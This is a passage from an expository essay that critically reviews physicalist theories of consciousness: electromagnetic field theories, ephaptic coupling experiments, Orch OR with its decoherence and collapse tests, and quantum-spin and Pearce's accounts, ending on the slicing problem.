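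The first complaint is a reason to doubt IIT, but a theory can have unbelievable consequences and still be scientific. The second complaint is more serious. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience with a structure of causes and effects, from "weak" IIT, which looks for measures of information that accompany consciousness in particular experiments. The weak version is ordinary science, and the clinical index is one of its successes. But the conclusion that conventional computers can't be conscious depends on the strong version, which researchers have hardly begun to test.

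Nobody has calculated $\Phi$ for a real physical system. One obstacle is the number of subsets to consider, which is about $10^{35}$ for just 117 units. But Barrett and colleagues argue that more computing power would not be enough, because $\Phi$ isn't well defined for real systems. The calculation requires separate units that change state in steps, whereas physicists describe matter with continuous fields. Barrett and colleagues think the theory must be reformulated in terms of fields before it can apply to the physical world.

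## Electromagnetic field theories

Electromagnetic field theorists start with the brain's electromagnetic field, which is continuous, rather than with separate units. They hold that an experience is part of this field, and that neurons matter because their activity shapes it.

When a neuron receives a signal, ions flow into it at some places and out at others. Current flows through the surrounding fluid to complete the circuit, so the voltage in the fluid varies from place to place. The electric field $\mathbf{E}$ measures how steeply the voltage $V$ changes. If a current $I$ enters the fluid at one point, then at a distance $r$

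$$V = \frac{\rho I}{4\pi r}, \qquad |\mathbf{E}| = \frac{\rho I}{4\pi r^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's electrical resistivity. A whole neuron's field weakens faster, roughly with the cube of the distance, because its inward and outward currents largely cancel from far away. The currents also produce a very weak magnetic field.

The fields of different neurons add together. When many parallel cells are active at once, their fields reinforce one another enough for electrodes on the scalp to detect them. Inside a living brain these fields are typically weaker than 5 millivolts per millimetre, with voltage changes of less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron has to gain about 25 millivolts before it fires.

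Field theorists make an identity claim like Place and Smart's, but they identify experience with a pattern in an electromagnetic field instead of a neural process. On their view, a headache is part of the field, not something the field causes or carries information about. Since electrical appliances have fields too, these theorists must say which part of which field they mean, and they disagree about this.

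### Pockett's patterns and McFadden's information

Susan Pockett identifies conscious perceptions with certain patterns that the electromagnetic field forms in space and time in a waking mammal's brain. Some of her evidence came from Walter Freeman's recordings of rabbits, in which the spatial pattern of electrical activity changed with the significance of an odour. According to *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, she later specified that the pattern is radial, with a neutral region in the middle that lies in the fourth of the cortex's six layers. Such patterns appear when brain areas send signals back and forth, a process researchers have linked to consciousness. But that link equally supports Lamme's theory, which ties experience to the feedback itself.

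*Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* describes consciousness in Pockett's theory as a by-product without effects, but in the conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, the field helps to control the body. McFadden (2020), the author of CEMI theory, argues in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* that computers integrate information only over time. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* gives the example of a computer that forecasts rain. The output of the last logic gate depends on all the weather data, but no physical thing contains all that data at once. A field combines many influences at one place and time, as when a compass needle responds to the magnetism of the whole planet. McFadden concludes that only a field can physically hold the unified information in an experience.

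A compass needle is a poor example of how a field integrates information. Its direction depends on the sum of the magnetic fields acting on it, and we can't recover the individual fields from that sum, just as we can't tell whether 7 came from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. To recover the detail, we would have to compare the field at many places, which are as separate from each other as neurons are. A field theorist can instead explain the unity of consciousness by the field's continuity, but then the integration of information adds nothing to the explanation.

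According to the CEMI theory, the brain's electromagnetic field affects neurons by slightly raising or lowering the voltage across their membranes. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* explains that the size of the effect depends on how close a neuron is to firing and how it is oriented in the field. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* adds that more neurons are close to firing when we are undecided. McFadden thinks the field can then determine whether these neurons fire, and he bases free will on this influence. His theory therefore requires the brain's own fields to be strong enough to alter when neurons fire.

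### Experiments on ephaptic coupling

Ephaptic coupling is the influence of electric fields on neurons without synapses. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) measured it in slices of cortex from young rats. They placed up to twelve fine electrodes in and around the cells and used drugs to block the synapses. One electrode supplied an oscillating current, which produced fields of about 0.7 to 6 millivolts per millimetre, similar to those in a living brain.

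The field changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt, far too little to make a resting cell fire. The researchers then injected a steady current into 25 neurons to make them fire, typically two to four times a second. The field shifted the timing of the impulses so that they tended to occur at the same stage of the field's cycle, but it did not change their number. When the researchers recorded four neighbouring neurons together, all four responded this way, although their synapses were silent.

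A simple calculation shows how such a small voltage can have this effect. If a neuron's voltage climbs 10 millivolts in 100 milliseconds before it fires, an extra half millivolt brings the impulse forward by

$$\Delta t = \frac{0.5\ \text{mV}}{0.1\ \text{mV/ms}} = 5\ \text{ms}.$$

*The goo that binds us* cites computer models in which fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre shift impulses by 1 to 3 milliseconds.

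The effect in the rat neurons was strongest for slow rhythms. At one cycle per second, a field of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre was enough, but at 30 cycles per second the field had to be over seven times as strong. This is awkward for field theorists, because the slow rhythm is typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia, whereas *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* associates consciousness with synchrony at 30 to 80 cycles per second.

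Fields may be able to start activity as well as adjust its timing. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang and colleagues, 2019) describes waves in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The waves resembled those of deep sleep and travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. They kept the same speed when the researchers blocked both the synapses and the gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. *Propagation of Epileptiform Activity Can Be Independent of Synaptic Transmission* (Zhang, Ladas and colleagues, 2014) had already reported that seizure-like activity can spread at this speed without synapses.

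Dominique Durand's group then cut the tissue in two. Durand reports in *Neural WiFi* that the waves still crossed the cut if the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres. His group also built a circuit that cancelled the field at one place in the tissue, and the waves stopped there. This test is stronger evidence than the drugs provide, because it removes the proposed cause directly. Durand says that other scientists were incredulous and that his group tried and failed to disprove the idea.

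Two more experiments support this result. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, the two halves of cut slices of visual cortex influenced each other's slow rhythms, though imperfectly. Rotating one half eliminated the effect, as expected if it depends on how the fields line up. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports that waves of 5 to 50 cycles per second, too weak to make neurons fire, crossed a cut in six hippocampal slices. But slices lack most of a brain's normal input, and fields may matter less when neurons also receive thousands of other signals. Durand mentions only preliminary evidence of waves crossing a cut in living mice.

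Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, used mathematical models and machine learning to test whether electric fields help link the brain areas that store a memory. They studied a task in which the subject sees a location, remembers it through a delay and then looks towards it, and they report evidence that fields do help. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* calls this direct evidence that fields shape memory networks. That is too strong, because Pinotsis and Miller inferred the influence from models and did not alter the field to see whether memory changed. Neurons that store a location also produce a field, so the field would vary with the memory even if it had no effect on the neurons.

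Recent work has mostly involved better models. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* simulates a connection in the cerebellum where one kind of cell wraps its endings around another and inhibits it electrically. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, calculate the voltages inside neurons, across their membranes and in the surrounding fluid at the same time, because simpler models usually neglect how these affect one another.

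### From an effect on neurons to a conscious field

Evidence that fields affect neurons doesn't show that fields are conscious. Temperature also affects neurons, but nobody concludes that a brain's temperature is its experience. Electrical inhibition in the cerebellum is one of the best-documented cases of ephaptic coupling, yet people don't seem to need the cerebellum for conscious experience.

Field theorists' argument from magnetic stimulation is also weak because a typical pulse induces a field of around 100 millivolts per millimetre in the cortex, at least twenty times stronger than the brain's own fields usually are. The effects of such pulses are therefore little evidence of what the brain's weaker fields do. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* nevertheless presents, as part of McFadden's evidence, the claim that magnetic stimulation makes nerves fire with fields as strong as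 the brain's own.

Experiments that rely on reports can't easily settle whether electromagnetic field theories are correct. If researchers altered the brain's field without altering when any neuron fired, the person's report would stay the same whatever happened to their experience. If the firing changed too, an ordinary neural theory would also predict a different report.

*An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics* raises a related objection. If a slab of cortex that generates an experience lost its outgoing connections but stayed in place, its field would still spread through the brain, so field theorists seem committed to saying that the person could still report the experience. The field would then have to influence the neurons that control speech. This seems unlikely, because the waves in Durand's slices could not cross even half a millimetre, though weaker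 effects on timing might reach further. A field theorist could say instead that the person has the experience but can't report it, but the theory would then predict experiences that nobody could confirm by asking.

### A subject as a closed pocket

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use topology to address the boundary problem. Topology studies features that survive stretching and bending but not cutting, such as the hole in a rubber ring. They propose that a conscious subject is a pocket of the electromagnetic field that is closed in both space and time. A pocket is either closed or open, so it has a sharp edge, which field strength doesn't provide because it declines gradually with distance.

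They suggest that such pockets form when the brain's currents twist the field until field lines (curves that follow the field's direction) close on themselves and enclose a region. They compare this to twisting a long balloon to seal off one section. While the pocket lasts, energy in a certain range of frequencies can't enter or leave it. Their physical examples include solutions to Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, in which beams of light form knots, and light that stays inside a piece of glass because it reflects off the inner surface.

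A pocket might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds. In *The View From My Topological Pocket*, Gómez-Emilsson (2023) considers durations of a few dozen milliseconds, long enough for fast brain rhythms to join smaller pockets. When one pocket collapses, another forms. If each encloses activity from the brain's short-term memory, it carries traces of its predecessors, so there seems to be one lasting subject.

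The other closed pockets, perhaps billions of them, would have brief and rudimentary experiences, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call "mind-dust". They don't find this number troubling, since we already accept that a body contains some 30 trillion cells. To explain why only one pocket is you, they say only one can enclose a given piece of activity at a time. But they also accept that pockets may lie inside larger pockets, in which case both pockets enclose the activity in the inner one.

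A pocket needs no force beyond those of ordinary physics to have effects. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compare a pocket to a traffic jam. Each driver responds only to nearby cars, but once a jam has formed, nobody in it can go faster than ten miles an hour. Similarly, a pocket could tip a decision when the neurons involved are evenly balanced. Gómez-Emilsson points out that the topology of a field can have enormous effects. Solar flares, for example, occur when magnetic field lines in the sun's atmosphere change how they connect and release stored energy.

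To test the proposal, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would map the brain's field, search the map for closed pockets, and disrupt them with targeted pulses. They predict that disrupting the right pocket would briefly end the whole experience, not just change its contents. But the pulses would also disturb neurons, and most theories allow that a large enough disturbance causes unconsciousness. Their other prediction, that the pockets that matter for consciousness are roughly the same size, is more useful because it could help decide between McFadden's brain-wide field and theories that place experience in much smaller regions.

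### Whether the brain could form such a pocket

At the frequencies of brain rhythms, the electric field is almost exactly the downward slope of the voltage:

$$\mathbf{E} = -\nabla V$$

Voltage falls all the way along an electric field line, so the line can't return to its starting point, just as a path that always goes downhill can't form a loop. Changing magnetic fields allow exceptions, but those in the brain are so weak that the exceptions are tiny. Magnetic field lines have the opposite problem because, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note, they almost always form closed loops, and they do so around the cable of a kettle as well as in a brain. A loop also isn't a sealed surface, so it doesn't enclose a volume. Surfaces of equal voltage can be sealed, but they lie inside one another like the contours of a hill, and nothing marks one of them as the boundary of a conscious subject.

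The examples from optics don't help much either. Light can form a knot or stay trapped in glass because its wavelength is small compared with the knot or the glass. In empty space, a wave of 40 cycles per second is 7,500 kilometres long. Brain tissue shortens it to roughly a kilometre, still thousands of times longer than a head. A pocket made by brain rhythms would need another kind of boundary, such as a surface between field lines that lead to different sources. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present their account as conceptual, and say they are preparing a technical paper about which closed boundaries could plausibly occur in the brain.

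### Scalp electrodes and scanner magnets

The brain's field extends beyond the skull. A theorist who relies on field strength can say that the field outside is too weak to matter. Mostyn Jones, for example, identifies experience with the energy in strong local fields, which fade before reaching another person's brain.

Scalp electrodes detect many of the rhythms that researchers associate with consciousness. This is a difficulty for closed pockets, because energy in a pocket's frequency range is supposed to stay inside. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy can say that the energy escapes when a pocket collapses. If so, recordings should show a burst of energy at each collapse, but nobody seems to have looked for these bursts.

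MRI scanners provide a harder test. A typical scanner has a magnetic field of 3 tesla, while the brain's own is probably no stronger than a billionth of a tesla, even inside the head. Yet people in scanners remain conscious and describe what they see. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, proponents of the CEMI theory hold that the brain's conductive fluid keeps external fields out, as a metal cage would. But a metal cage blocks steady electric fields, not steady magnetic ones, and MRI depends on both the magnet's field and radio waves reaching the brain.

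A better reply for CEMI theorists is that a steady magnetic field has little effect on slowly moving ions, so the electric field that neurons respond to hardly changes. This reply also works for Pockett if the patterns she means are electric.

It doesn't help anyone who identifies a subject with a pocket of closed magnetic field lines. Let $B_0$ be the strength of the scanner's field, which points the same way throughout the head, and let $b$ be the greatest strength of the brain's field. In the scanner's direction, the total field is everywhere at least

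$$B_0 - b > 0.$$

Every magnetic field line therefore runs forward through the head and cannot close inside it. The same is true outside the scanner, because the Earth's magnetic field, at about 50 millionths of a tesla, is some 50,000 times as strong as the brain's. If consciousness required closed loops in the total magnetic field inside the head, nobody on Earth would be conscious.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't discuss scanners. They could say that only the part of the field that the brain produces counts, but there is only one magnetic field at each point. Separating it by source is a way of calculating it and doesn't create a boundary in the field.

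### Fields that pass through one another

If two sources produce fields $\mathbf{E}_1$ and $\mathbf{E}_2$ on their own, together they produce

$$\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2.$$

Electromagnetic fields pass through each other unchanged in empty space, which is why the beams of two torches can cross and continue as before. A boundary in a field therefore can't block anything there. When fields seem to block or trap something, matter is responsible. For example, glass traps light by reflecting it, and hot gas carries the currents that hold the sun's magnetic field in place.

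In the brain, neurons would have to do this. A neuron fires only when its voltage passes a threshold, so it doesn't simply add up fields. But it responds only to the field at its own membrane, and whether the field lines close somewhere else makes no difference to it. If we know the field at every neuron, we can work out all the field's effects on neurons without knowing where the pockets are.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't reply to this point directly, but their traffic jam analogy suggests an answer. We could predict every car's movement from the cars around it, and the jam would still be real and would still help explain why everyone is late. This is a fair defence of the claim that pockets could have effects, but a jam is an arrangement of cars. If a pocket exists only because neurons hold it in place, its boundary is a feature of the neurons and the field together, and the theorist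 needs a further reason to identify the subject with the field alone.

### Observers in motion

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also favour topology because they think observers moving at different speeds will agree about it, whereas they may disagree about synchrony. But such observers divide the electromagnetic field into electric and magnetic parts differently. For an observer moving at velocity $\mathbf{v}$, the parts of the field at right angles to the motion become

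$$\mathbf{E}' = \gamma\,(\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B}), \qquad \mathbf{B}' = \gamma\left(\mathbf{B} - \frac{\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{E}}{c^2}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ is the magnetic field and $\gamma$ is again the stretching factor from special relativity.

An observer at rest relative to a single charged particle finds only an electric field, whose lines run straight outwards. For an observer flying past, the particle is moving and therefore acts as a current, with circular magnetic field lines around its path. An observer's motion can therefore determine whether magnetic loops are present at all, as well as stretch or squeeze them.

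In *The View From My Topological Pocket*, Gómez-Emilsson claims that the topology of a vector field is the same for all observers. But he says he isn't sure this holds for every topological feature of the electromagnetic field, because he did not yet fully understand technical points that Creon Levit had raised. He adds that he is mainly recommending a general kind of explanation. The example of the charged particle suggests that his doubt is justified, at least for magnetic field lines.

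He could specify the brain's own rest frame, but theorists who rely on synchrony can do the same, so topology would lose its advantage over their views. He could also define the boundary using a quantity that all observers agree on, such as $\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{B}$, which is zero wherever the electric and magnetic fields are at right angles. But the magnetic field in an ordinary head is almost entirely the Earth's, so the surfaces where this quantity is zero would move through your brain whenever you turned your head.

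## Quantum theories

Field theorists can describe the brain's field with nineteenth-century physics, but other physicalists think that consciousness depends on quantum mechanics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of states that would ordinarily exclude each other, such as being on the left and being on the right. These alternatives can interfere, cancelling in some places and reinforcing each other in others, which wouldn't happen if we simply didn't know where the particle was. Two particles are entangled when we can't break down their joint state into a separate state for each. Decoherence occurs when an object in a superposition becomes entangled with its surroundings. If an air molecule bounces off an object that is in two places at once, the molecule's path carries information about the object's position, and the interference becomes practically impossible to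 detect.

### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The physicist Roger Penrose came to quantum mechanics through a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Suppose that a computer program $F$ proves theorems of arithmetic and never contradicts itself. If $F$ can prove enough of basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence $G_F$ that it can't prove. Penrose argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program $F$ captures every method by which human mathematicians can establish a truth.
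2. If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G_F$.
3. Mathematicians who understand $F$ can see that $G_F$ is true.
4. Therefore they can establish a truth that $F$ can't prove, and no such program exists.

The standard objection is to the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that $G_F$ is true *if* $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional too. To conclude that $G_F$ is true, mathematicians would have to know that $F$ is consistent. A program that captured all of human mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and they might have no way to check its consistency. Experts can be wrong even about simple systems. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Hilary Putnam made this objection to a similar argument in 1960. Penrose later revised his argument to try to avoid the objection, but few logicians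 accept the new version.

If the argument succeeded, it would show that mathematical understanding isn't computable. That wouldn't by itself show the same of experience, since having a headache, for example, requires no mathematical insight. Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though often very slowly, so he looks for it in the collapse of superpositions.

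### Collapse in microtubules

In textbook quantum mechanics, a superposition collapses into one of its alternatives when someone measures it. Penrose thinks that gravity causes collapse without any observer. An object in two places would curve spacetime in two different ways, and he argues that such a combination is unstable. Let $\delta\rho$ be the difference between the two arrangements of mass. In the convention that Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) use in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, the gravitational self-energy of this difference and the time to collapse are

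$$E_G = \frac{G}{2}\iint \frac{\delta\rho(\mathbf{r})\,\delta\rho(\mathbf{r}')}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}'|}\,d^3r\,d^3r', \qquad \tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. More displaced mass means more energy and a quicker collapse.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff built this rule into a theory called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), in which the relevant collapses happen in microtubules. These are hollow protein filaments, about 25 nanometres wide, that serve as scaffolding inside cells. They are made of tubulin, a protein whose molecules can take different shapes. In Orch OR, many tubulins enter an entangled superposition of shapes, and when it collapses, a moment of experience occurs. As Campero and colleagues point out, this is roughly the converse of the idea that consciousness causes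 collapse.

Penrose and Hameroff originally set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) estimates that this would involve about $2 \times 10^{10}$ tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. Since 2014 the theory has also allowed ten million collapses per second. Each superposition then has to last only $10^{-7}$ seconds, but it must include about $10^{15}$ tubulins. To match the slower pace of perception, Penrose and Hameroff appeal to beats, like the slow pulsing heard when two notes are slightly out of tune. The beats could arise where microtubules point in opposite directions, which Ma and Wang say happens only in certain parts of neurons. This might also explain why skin cells, which have microtubules too, don't seem to be conscious.

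Penrose suggests that qualia are embedded in the geometry of spacetime and that collapse gives access to them. Ma and Wang object that nothing in the theory determines which collapse would feel like seeing red. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that an agent needs copies of its model of the world to deliberate, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown quantum state to be copied. Defenders of Orch OR can say that only consciousness is quantum and deliberation is classical, but then they have to explain what consciousness contributes to a decision.

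### How long a superposition could last

The best-known objection to Orch OR is that the brain is too warm and wet. Tegmark (1999) put numbers on this in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane some 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were both firing and not firing, all these ions would be both inside and outside, and a collision with any one of them would be enough to destroy the superposition. If $N$ ions each undergo $\Lambda$ collisions per second, the superposition lasts about

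$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{N\Lambda} \approx 10^{-20}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about $10^{-14}$ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the electrical polarization that travels along the tube and is in two places at once. He estimated how quickly the nearest ion outside would disturb it:

$$\tau \sim \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\, a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{N q^2 s}.$$

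Here $a$ is the distance to the ion, $m$ its mass, $T$ the temperature, $N$ the number of elementary charges $q$ in the kink, and $s$ the distance between the kink's two positions ($\epsilon_0$ and $k$ are physical constants). The result is about $10^{-13}$ seconds, whereas thoughts and movements take hundredths of a second or more.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model, since Orch OR concerns tubulins in two shapes, not travelling kinks. They took $s$ to be about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller than Tegmark's value, and changed how the formula treats tubulin's electric charge. They added that the cell's energy supply might counteract decoherence, as in a laser, and that a gel of the protein actin might order the water around microtubules and shield them.

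| Superposition | Estimated duration in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron firing and not firing | $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-19}$ | Tegmark |
| a kink at two places in a microtubule | $10^{-13}$ | Tegmark |
| tubulin in two shapes | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Hagan and colleagues |
| tubulin in two shapes, with ordered water | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | Hagan and colleagues |

Most of the gain comes from the smaller value of $s$, which is questionable. Decoherence depends on how far the charges actually move, though moving a nucleus by its own width may be enough to produce most of the gravitational energy. Hagan and colleagues themselves start by assuming that a change of shape moves tubulin's mass by about 0.2 nanometres, a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves. With that value of $s$ and all their other corrections to the formula, the duration falls to between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-9}$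 seconds.

They also object that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the reverse of what physicists observe. This is a real defect, but it arises because Tegmark assumed, as a concession, that the disturbing ion's position was as definite as quantum mechanics allows. A more realistic assumption would give the superposition a shorter lifetime.

In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they reject Tegmark's broader conclusion that the brain can't be a quantum system in any relevant sense. Penrose and Hameroff now allow faster collapses, which reduce the time a superposition must last, but a superposition of $10^{15}$ tubulins also has far more parts that the surroundings can disturb.

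### Looking for collapse under a mountain

Another physicist, Lajos Diósi, had independently arrived at the same collapse time. Unlike Penrose, he also described how collapse happens. In his model, random noise constantly jostles all matter, and jostled charges give off faint radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation using a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays.

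The expected radiation depends on $R_0$, the width over which the model spreads each particle's mass. (If particles were points, $E_G$ would be infinite.) For this detector and about 62 days of data, the expected number of events was

$$\frac{1.8\times 10^{-29}\ \text{m}^3}{R_0^3}.$$

Penrose had suggested setting $R_0$ to the actual spread of the nuclei, which is about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ metres in cold germanium. That value implies about 144,000 events. The detector recorded 576, and known sources of radioactivity accounted for about 506 of them. Donadi and colleagues concluded that $R_0$ must be at least $5.4 \times 10^{-11}$ metres, which rules out the combination of Diósi's model with Penrose's value. XENONnT, a detector built to search for dark matter, has since raised the limit to $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ metres.

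Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, stress that these experiments didn't test the rule $\tau \approx \hbar/E_G$ itself. Penrose hasn't proposed a mechanism for collapse, so his argument doesn't predict radiation. To test the rule directly, physicists would have to put something like a small mirror into a superposition and time its collapse, which is still too difficult.

The limit does matter to Orch OR if its defenders adopt Diósi's model. Their tubulin counts assume that the mass of a nucleus is concentrated within a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). If the mass is instead spread over more than the width of an atom, shifting the nucleus by a few femtometres hardly changes its distribution, so $E_G$ is much smaller and collapse takes much longer. Defenders who reject Diósi's model need another one.

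If physicists detected gravitational collapse, they would confirm one premise of Orch OR without learning anything about experience, since collapse would happen in germanium as well as in brains. A negative result from a direct test would be more informative, because Orch OR would be false if large superpositions outlasted $\hbar/E_G$.

### Rats, anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff thinks that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They exposed eight male rats to the anaesthetic isoflurane in repeated sessions and recorded how long each rat took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After three to six sessions, they injected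 each rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules, and continued the sessions. The rats then took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight showed an increase.

Because the sessions with the drug always came last, the rats may have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimate that this could account for at most about 40 seconds of the delay. But without eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, which tolerance alone might explain. Four other rats, which never received the drug, also took 69 seconds longer near the end of about 70 days of sessions than at the start. A control group tested on the same schedule without the drug would have made the result much easier to interpret.

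Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the finding with different drugs that act on microtubules. The evidence from people is mixed. Surgical patients who had received chemotherapy that stabilizes microtubules needed more opioids, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

If the effect is real, microtubules help to determine how isoflurane works. That wouldn't show that a quantum state is involved, because microtubules also transport materials inside neurons, and stabilizing them could affect ordinary signalling. Other changes also alter sensitivity to anaesthetics. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes altered sensitivity in worms and mice with defective mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced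 hypnosis* reports that destroying one group of inhibitory neurons made mice more resistant.

Experiments on microtubules outside the body provide more direct evidence of quantum effects. When light excites an amino acid in tubulin, the energy can move along the filament. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, it moved 6.6 nanometres in one experiment, but only 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another, etomidate. Ma and Wang think that coherent quantum motion explains the distance better than random hopping does. If they are right, quantum effects can survive in microtubules at ordinary temperatures. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin molecule, and Orch OR requires a single quantum state that spans billions of them.

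### Nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher looks for longer-lasting quantum states in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which interact only weakly with their surroundings. He proposes that clusters of calcium and phosphate protect the nuclei's spin, a quantum property that makes each nucleus act like a tiny magnet. Entangled clusters in different neurons could then make those neurons release neurotransmitters together.

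Ma and Wang describe a test in mice in which lowering brain calcium deepened anaesthesia and adding calcium reversed the effect. Calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none, and this counts against Fisher's proposal. Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin seem to be weaker anaesthetics than those without, but known chemical reactions that depend on spin could explain the difference without entangled clusters. Even a clear effect of nuclear spin on anaesthesia would not show whether spins are part of experience or only affect the chemistry that supports it.

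### Pearce's brief superpositions

The philosopher David Pearce accepts decoherence times like Tegmark's and builds a theory of consciousness on them. *Non-Materialist Physicalism* assumes that superpositions never collapse. Pearce starts from a version of Russellian monism on which the fields of quantum physics are, in their inner nature, experience. He uses superposition to solve the binding problem. He thinks that when a yellow ball flies past, the neurons that process its colour, shape and motion are parts of one quantum state rather than separate objects, and that this state is your experience of a single ball. Each such state lasts less than a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds). *All At Sea?*, an appendix to his paper, describes minds that run at up to sextillions of frames per second.

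For a simplified example, take a neuron $C$ that responds to colour and a neuron $M$ that responds to motion. One entangled superposition of the two is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big(|\text{firing}\rangle_C|\text{firing}\rangle_M + |\text{resting}\rangle_C|\text{resting}\rangle_M\Big).$$

When two neurons are entangled, neither has a complete quantum state of its own, so the pair is unified in a way that two neurons firing in step are not. But something has to entangle them first. If they are 3 centimetres apart, even light takes $10^{-10}$ seconds to travel between them, which is at least 100,000 times as long as Pearce's states last.

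Pearce can reply that if superpositions never collapse, decoherence only spreads them into the surroundings and never destroys them. He does say that a looser coherence persists in the wider world. But then he has to explain why your experience stops at your neurons, since they soon become entangled with the surrounding fluid and eventually with the air in the room. If the rapid loss of detectable interference is supposed to mark the boundary, the boundary is gradual.

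Pearce proposes to test his theory on networks of neurons grown in a dish. Researchers would use molecular matter-wave interferometry, a technique that detects interference between the alternative paths of a molecule, to look for signs that the neurons are in superpositions. He thinks this will require the next generation of instruments. If sufficiently sensitive instruments didn't detect the predicted interference, his theory would be false.

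A positive result would be less informative about consciousness. Tegmark also expects neurons to enter superpositions that decohere almost at once, and without collapse, liver cells should do the same. Detecting the interference would therefore support the view that quantum mechanics applies to neurons, which many physicists already accept. To support Pearce's account of binding, researchers would need evidence that the superpositions differ depending on whether experience is unified, but a network in a dish can't report what it experiences.

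## How well physicalist theories answer the slicing and fractional problems

If consciousness grows with a physical quantity such as the energy of a field, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest, each half of a sliced system is less conscious than the whole was. Slicing may then turn one subject into two, but it does not increase the total amount of consciousness.

They also suggest that there may be no direction in which a conscious field could be cut into two working copies. If there is, they expect each half to be diminished in some way, perhaps slower, more prone to error, less detailed or less intense. Errors and lost detail don't distinguish physicalism from functionalism, because a half with those defects would run a different computation, so functionalists would also expect its experience to differ. The hard case is two halves that each do exactly what the whole did, with half the energy.

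### When two halves add up to no more than the whole

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't specify how consciousness depends on energy, and their answer works only for some kinds of dependence. Let $E$ now stand for a system's energy, and let $f(E)$ be the amount of consciousness that goes with it. A cut down the middle leaves two systems with energy $E/2$ each, so the total doesn't rise only if

$$f(E) \geq 2f(E/2).$$

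If consciousness is proportional to energy, slicing a system in half leaves the total unchanged. If it is proportional to the square of the energy, each half has a quarter of the original amount, and the total falls by half. But if it is proportional to the square root, each half keeps about 71%, and the total rises by about 41%. To prevent slicing from increasing the total, consciousness must therefore grow at least in proportion to energy.

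Repeated cuts magnify the difference. If $f(E) = E^a$, then $n$ rounds of slicing multiply the total by

$$2^{n(1-a)}.$$

After nine rounds, the square-root rule ($a = \tfrac{1}{2}$) multiplies the total by about 23, while the square rule ($a = 2$) divides it by 512. A functionalist who attributes a full experience to every running copy is in effect using $a = 0$, which multiplies the total by 512.

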